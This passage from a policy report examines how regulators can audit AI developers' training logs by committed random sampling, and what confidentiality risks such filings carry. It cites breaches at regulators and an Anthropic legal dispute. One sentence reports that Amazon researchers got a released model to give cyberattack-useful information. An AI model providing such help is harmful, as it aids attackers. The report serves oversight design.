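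In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied cherry-picking in an experiment with 414 students. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show a receiver one ball, or up to three in other sessions, and earned more when the receiver thought the urn was more likely to be red. Senders could not fake a ball, and both players knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

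If a sender draws one ball and shows it, an A is good evidence that the urn is red. But a sender who can choose from 50 balls will have an A to show 99.5% of the time even if the urn is yellow, so an A is then almost no evidence of a red urn. The table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the best possible guess from what senders showed, where 1 is perfect.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls to choose from | Correlation in theory | Correlation in the experiment |
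|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Some choice can help, since receivers learned more from three balls picked from ten than from three drawn at random. When senders picked three from 50, the effect of selection outweighed the information in the balls shown. Senders still did better than the theory predicted, partly because a minority refused to mislead. About 17% of senders in those sessions showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, and they earned less as a result. Regulators would be unwise to count on the same scruples from a company with a product launch at stake.

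Receivers understood that the senders were selecting, but underestimated how much this mattered. When the pool grew to 50, they lowered their guesses by only about two-thirds as much as they should have.

A regulator might respond by requiring every developer to show a fixed number of records. Farina and colleagues find that such rules do little when the pool is large, because senders already show nearly as many items as they can, but pick the best ones. A training log with a million records is a far larger pool than their 50 balls, so requiring a developer to show 300 records of its own choice would be close to worthless.

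### Letting the verifier choose

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what a listener should do if they can check only part of a speaker's claim. In one of their examples, a job applicant claims to have done well in two earlier jobs, but the employer has time to call only one reference. If the applicant picks the reference, having done well in one job is enough to pass the check. If the applicant must first describe both jobs and the employer then tosses a coin to choose the reference, the employer has a one-in-two chance of catching an applicant who did badly in one of them.

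Whether random checks are better depends on the question. Suppose a listener wants to accept only if at least two of three facts are good, and each fact is equally likely to be good or bad. If the listener asks the speaker to name two good facts and checks one of those at random, the answer is wrong 3 times in 16, compared with 4 in 16 for the best rule that doesn't use chance. But suppose a regulator wants to know whether the average licensed share of two datasets is at least half, and each share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Checking one dataset at random gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Letting the developer pick the dataset, but requiring it to be at least two-thirds licensed, reduces that to a sixth.

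*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) compared the two arrangements in the laboratory. The sender made a claim about two numbers, and either the sender or the receiver chose which one to reveal. Senders who had the choice usually revealed the higher number and exaggerated the other. Receivers still earned about the same in both versions, which agrees with a later theoretical result by Glazer and Rubinstein.

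This result is evidence against assuming that the verifier must always choose which records are shown. But it comes from a setting where the sender has two numbers and can hide only one, and the receiver knows that the hidden one is probably lower. The result probably doesn't carry over to a log where the developer could show 300 records and hide more than a million.

How much a random check can reveal also depends on what the sender wants. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, show that a receiver who can verify only one dimension of a claim can often learn everything by choosing that dimension at random. This works when looking better on one dimension benefits the sender less the better it already looks on the others. If it benefits the sender more, full learning is impossible.

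In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener cannot punish a lie. A regulator that can demand records and fine a developer for false ones deters more lying with each check, because a developer caught even once is fined as well as having its claim rejected. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that a developer will lie only if it thinks it is very likely to get away with it.

### How many records to open

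If a share f of the records is false and the verifier opens k records at random, the chance of opening at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, opening 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. In general, the number of openings needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of records that are false. Opening 300 records works about as well on a log of a million records as on a log of a billion. If the fine is large enough that a 50% risk of detection deters fraud, 69 openings would be enough at the same 1% rate.

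Suppose the developer in the running example used 10^25 FLOP but declares 7.8 × 10^24. The developer declares the same 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP in every record, so the false records do not stand out. The number of false records depends on how much computation the developer hides in each one.

| True FLOP in a false record | False records | Share of the log | Openings for 95% | Openings for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
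| 2 times the declared figure | 296,000 | 28% | 10 | 14 |
| 10 times | 33,000 | 3.1% | 95 | 145 |
| 100 times | 3,000 | 0.3% | about 1,050 | about 1,610 |

The developer therefore has a reason to concentrate the fraud in a few records. But a step that used 100 times the declared computation would have taken the cluster almost four minutes instead of 2.3 seconds. A verifier with reliable timings could scan the whole log for such steps and use the random openings to look for fraud spread across more records.

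Choi and colleagues designed tests that use little enough compute to cover every stretch of training, which makes it harder to hide fraud concentrated in a few stretches. But they accept that any method using much less compute than repeating the training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

These figures hold only if the verifier can recognise a false record after opening it, which requires an independent check such as a rerun of the step, a cloud company's rental records or a device that monitors the network. Without one, the verifier who opens 300 records would learn only that the developer had written them. If the check catches a false record only half the time, the verifier must open about 600 records instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one when 1% are false. Sampling a log cannot reveal training runs that the developer never logged, however large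 the sample.

Sampling is also a poor way to show that something is absent. If a disputed collection of books appears in only one record, the verifier has to open 95% of the log, or about 996,000 records, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### What the sample gives away

A random sample is representative, which makes it useful to a competitor as well. If 40% of the records are code, 300 random records will typically estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, since

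√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.028

The estimate will be within 5.5 points of the true value about 19 times in 20. The 300 records the developer picked, described at the start of this section, would have revealed much less to a competitor about the true mix.

The estimate is even more precise if each record contains a mixture of sources, as it would after a thorough shuffle. A record of 12.4 million tokens holds about 12,400 documents of 1,000 tokens each, so opening one record would reveal the share of code to within about half a percentage point.

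The sample also shows how the mix changed over time. About 75 of the 300 records would come from the last quarter of the run, enough to detect a large increase in code during that period that the overall share would not show.

The formula for the chance of catching a false record also gives the chance of exposing a secret. If 1% of records are false and a sample has a 95% chance of including one, it also has a 95% chance of exposing a data supplier that appears in 1% of records. The verifier can't enlarge the sample to catch more fraud without also making it more likely to expose secrets.

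The developer can limit what it exposes by opening only the fields that the claim needs. For a compute claim, it could keep the source names closed, but multiplying one FLOP figure by the number of records would still give the compute total.

If zero-knowledge proofs of training become practical, they could let an auditor test a larger sample without seeing more of the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier inside the proof on random entries from the committed dataset, then using a statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality to draw a conclusion about the rest. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 300 entries and 1 point with about 15,000. Showing an auditor 15,000 entries would disclose a great deal of text, but if the entries stay hidden, the larger sample only requires more computation.

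### Drawing the sample fairly

The developer has to commit to the log before anyone knows which records the verifier will open. Otherwise it could correct just those records.

The developer also must not control how the sample is drawn. In the running example, if 28% of the records are false, a random sample of 14 has about a 1% chance of missing all of them. A developer that could choose the random seed, the number that determines the sample, would need to try about 100 seeds to find a sample with no false records, which a computer could do in well under a second.

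Letting the verifier alone choose the records creates a different risk. An official could use a supposedly random check to look at the final days of training, when developers often use their best data. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer might avoid awkward records, or tell the developer early which records will be sampled.

A public source of randomness avoids both problems. The developer files its Merkle root and the number of records, and the two sides agree on how many to open and what counts as a failure. They also name the random number they will use, such as the first one that a particular public service publishes after noon the next day. If they could choose among numbers already published, one side might hold out for a favourable one. Anyone can then work out which records to open:

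```
seed = H(root, public random number)
for j = 1 to 300:
    open record number H(seed, j) mod 2^20
```

Here "mod 2^20" means the remainder after dividing by the number of records, which gives a position between 0 and 1,048,575.

The regulator and the developer can also create the random number together. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the seed is a hash of the two. Neither side can predict the result as long as the other chose its number at random and kept it secret. The side that reveals last can calculate the sample first and refuse to continue if it doesn't like the selection. The rules would have to treat a developer's refusal as a failed check, and require a public random number if the regulator refused.

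In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the auditor fixes its seed before training and reveals it only once the log is frozen, so the auditor can't change the seed after seeing the developer's hashes. The auditor can still pick a bad seed on purpose, but taking the seed from a public source of randomness would prevent this.

Timing also matters for tests of finished models. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate based on test data known in advance may not hold on fresh data.

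A regulator that uses a fair draw can also demand particular records that look suspicious. It should report these records separately, because the formula applies only to records drawn at random. A regulator that opened the 50 strangest records and found 10 false could not conclude that a fifth of the log was false.

The rules also have to cover records that the developer says it can't open. An honest developer may lose a few files when disks fail. But if a lost record carries no penalty, a dishonest developer can claim to have lost every false record in the sample, and the verifier again can't tell whether the evidence exists, as in the situation Dye described. The simplest rule is to count an unopened record as false. A more lenient rule would excuse a loss only if the developer had reported it before the draw, when it could not yet know which records the verifier would ask for.

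## How far a developer can trust a regulator with its records

A developer that hands over training records relies on the regulator to keep intruders out, ensure its staff keep the records confidential, use them only for the stated purpose, and interpret them correctly. If the regulator misreads the records, the mistake could lead it to fine an honest developer. Nobody has publicly reported that a regulator holds a training log for a frontier model, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries and other kinds of information.

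### Intrusions at authorities

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system American companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleges that one of them got around the login controls and took "test files", which companies can send to check that the system will accept their real filings. Some companies had put real, unpublished results in these files. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the hackers took 157 earnings announcements, and the scheme made $4.14 million in illegal trading profits. The breach became public only in September 2017. A developer could avoid the companies' mistake by testing a regulator's upload system with an invented log.

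In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency told Pfizer and BioNTech that intruders had accessed documents from their application for a COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) said that neither company's own systems had been breached. Some of the stolen documents appeared online in January, and the agency said that they had been altered first (Mezher, *Cyberattack*, 2021). A developer in this position could use its earlier commitment to the records to show that the leaked copies had been altered, but it would have to reveal the true records to someone.

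In January 2024, an intruder also reached a database of chemical sites' security plans held by CISA, the agency that advises other American organisations on cybersecurity. CISA (2024) told the companies running the sites that it had found no evidence that data had been stolen, but that the intruder might have seen their security plans and assessments of their weak points.

The longest known intrusion was at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Hackers watched more than 100 of its email accounts for over a year (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*). The emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and the OCC (2025) admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The OCC discovered the breach on 11 February 2025 but took nearly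 two months to establish its extent (Sagalow, 2025).

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Citigroup, which was under a stricter OCC order, kept sending it, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. Like Citigroup, a developer under investigation would probably have little freedom to withhold its records.

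Banks also send the OCC assessments of their own security flaws, as Mortgage Professional America's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach* notes. The European Commission's August questions about how AI developers prevent model theft call for similar material. Anyone who stole the answers could use them to attack the developers directly.

Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission disclosed three cyber incidents of its own in 2026. It detected the latest on 22 October and confirmed it publicly four weeks later. Kovacs (2026) reports in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that this attack exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a training website. Neither report mentions files from the AI Office.

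Two American bodies had breaches in the same year. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline in November and has not disclosed what the attackers may have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In June the national association of state insurance regulators lost data to a group that had used the same flaw in Oracle software against more than 100 organisations. The association says the group took financial reports that were already public, credit rating data on insurers' investments and old technical files. The hackers say they also took personal information, according to *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (SC Media, 2026). An authority can evidently lose records in an attack that did not target it specifically.

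### Developers leak too

Developers have trouble keeping secrets too. eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details, but no model weights or source code, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

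TechSpot reported that in the same month police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

These cases weaken any claim that records are safe as long as they stay with the developer. But a regulator's copy adds to the risk, as an auditor's does, even if the regulator has better security. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the log from the developer, and that thefts from the developer and the regulator are independent.

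| Who holds the log | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
|---|---|
| The developer only | 18% |
| The developer, and an equally secure regulator for one year | 20% |
| The developer, and a regulator four times as secure for all ten years | 22% |
| The developer, and an equally secure regulator for all ten years | 33% |

With these numbers, early deletion protects the developer slightly more than a fourfold improvement in the regulator's security does. A developer might therefore do better to press the regulator for a deletion date than for stronger defences, which it can't easily check.

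### Staff who leak and staff who leave

Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service, gave Donald Trump's tax returns to *The New York Times* and data on thousands of wealthy Americans to the news organisation ProPublica. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to obtain Trump's returns, used broad searches to disguise his purpose and evaded the controls on large downloads. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for the one offence he had admitted.

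That sentence may deter others, but the case came to light after journalists published what he had given them. A competitor that bought a data mix from an official would keep quiet about it.

Prosecutions are rare under the secrecy laws described earlier, and courts threw out the convictions over the KPMG inspection lists. Former staff can help a competitor without committing a crime, by applying what they learned from several developers' logs. For two years after leaving, EU officials must tell their former institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid work that conflicts with the institution's legitimate interests. American law limits when former officials can represent a company before the government on matters they handled, but mostly lets them do work for the company that doesn't involve contact with the government.

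### When the government is also an adversary

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, shows how information from a cooperative relationship can become evidence in a hostile one. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under a power Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

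According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's justification was a four-page memorandum that cited both Anthropic's public statements and its positions in private contract talks. The official who wrote it accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that this referred to a meeting where, by his account, Anthropic had offered to let the department call to request exceptions to the company's limits.

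On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. But a month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk in its systems, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

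Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. It argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Thayer (2026), defending the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that the California court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on.

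Neither court was dealing with training records. But the memorandum warned of hidden biases in the model, and officials could have searched a training log for data that taught Claude to refuse certain requests. Anthropic could have cited the same log in its defence.

The dispute also shows how quickly a developer's judgement of an authority can go out of date. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it complained about supply-chain risk only in 2026. A developer that had filed its log before then could not have taken it back. A friendlier agency would not have been an entirely safe choice either, since the Treasury, NASA and others began cutting ties with Anthropic within days of the President's order. Some later resumed work with the company, and news reports in April said that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying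 Mythos, its newest model.

### Where information travels next

A second episode involving Anthropic shows how quickly findings can move between agencies. The company released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. The government had tested the model and approved its release, a person close to the company said, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Amazon's researchers found they could get the model to provide information useful for cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report.

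On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any export of Fable and Mythos. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic added safeguards.

Officials may have had good reason to act quickly, and the warning came from a company rather than a confidential filing. But if the account of the earlier approval is right, approval from one part of the government gave Anthropic little protection from another. Likewise, a developer could face action from another part of the government over a training log that a safety office had found unobjectionable.

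The licence requirement covered transfers to any foreign person (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). If the European Commission had demanded access to Fable's weights that month, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply. One government can thus demand access that another forbids the developer to give.

Even strict secrecy laws leave room for records to be used in new ways. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people they wanted to deport, and it handed over about 47,000 that August. Federal judges disagreed about whether tax secrecy law allowed this. Many of those taxpayers had filed on the understanding that the IRS would not help to deport them. Official statistics have firmer legal protection, but a regulator that enforces the law can't work under those rules. A developer that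 files a log in Europe or America has to expect that some later government may use it for a purpose nobody mentioned at the time.

### Whether officials can read what they demand

A regulator may also lack the technical competence to interpret the records correctly. The Pentagon memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed model does not change on its own and that the company could neither access it nor shut it down. An official who misunderstood this could also misread a training log, for example by taking records of a later training run as proof that a developer had altered a model already in use.

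The Commission would not need many people for these checks. If it examined two models from each of 30 companies, and each check took an expert 20 working days, the total would be 1,200 days, or a year's work for six people at 200 days each. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many of them worked on research funding and industrial policy.

It is harder to find six people who could recognise a disguised training run. They would need to know how clusters schedule jobs, why a run stalls and what normal research looks like, and the developers they would inspect also want to hire them. A long ban on working for developers protects secrets, but it puts off the experts most able to understand them. A regulator with less expert staff may ask for the whole log because nobody is sure which fields matter, and so end up with more secrets to guard.

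### Why companies file anyway

Despite these failures, other industries give authorities secrets every day. Banks show examiners their loans and security plans, drug makers file their manufacturing processes, and chemical companies describe the weak points of dangerous sites. Known leaks are few compared with the number of filings, and none of the accounts above describes a competitor using stolen files to make a rival product. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine won EU approval less than two weeks after the companies disclosed the breach. Examiners working inside the banks kept their access after the OCC hack, which suggests that the banks distrusted the agency's computers more than its officials.

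AI developers have no obvious claim to be treated differently from industries that routinely file confidential records with regulators. But routine filing shows only that those industries can tolerate the risk of a leak, since a drug maker that refused to file could not sell its drugs. A drug maker can also patent a new compound, which bars competitors from selling it even if they steal the formula, while an AI developer's data mix is protected mainly by secrecy.

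Secrecy can also protect a weak regulator from criticism. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors could not know this, because supervisory findings are confidential. An AI regulator that read a worrying log and did nothing would be just as hard to criticise. A developer that complains about leaks may be more worried about scrutiny, and one that is content to file everything in secret may expect leniency.

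The small number of known leaks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because breaches can go unnoticed. Intruders at the OCC went undetected for more than a year, and the agency could not say whether anyone had sold the data, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. Public reports may make authorities look worse than developers, because American agencies must tell Congress about major breaches, while a private company generally has no duty to disclose the theft of its trade secrets.

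A developer could make some leaks traceable by giving each recipient a copy with small, harmless differences in layout. If a copy became public, the developer could tell whose it was. This would not expose an official who passed on the data mix from memory, or a competitor that used a leaked copy and never showed it to anyone.
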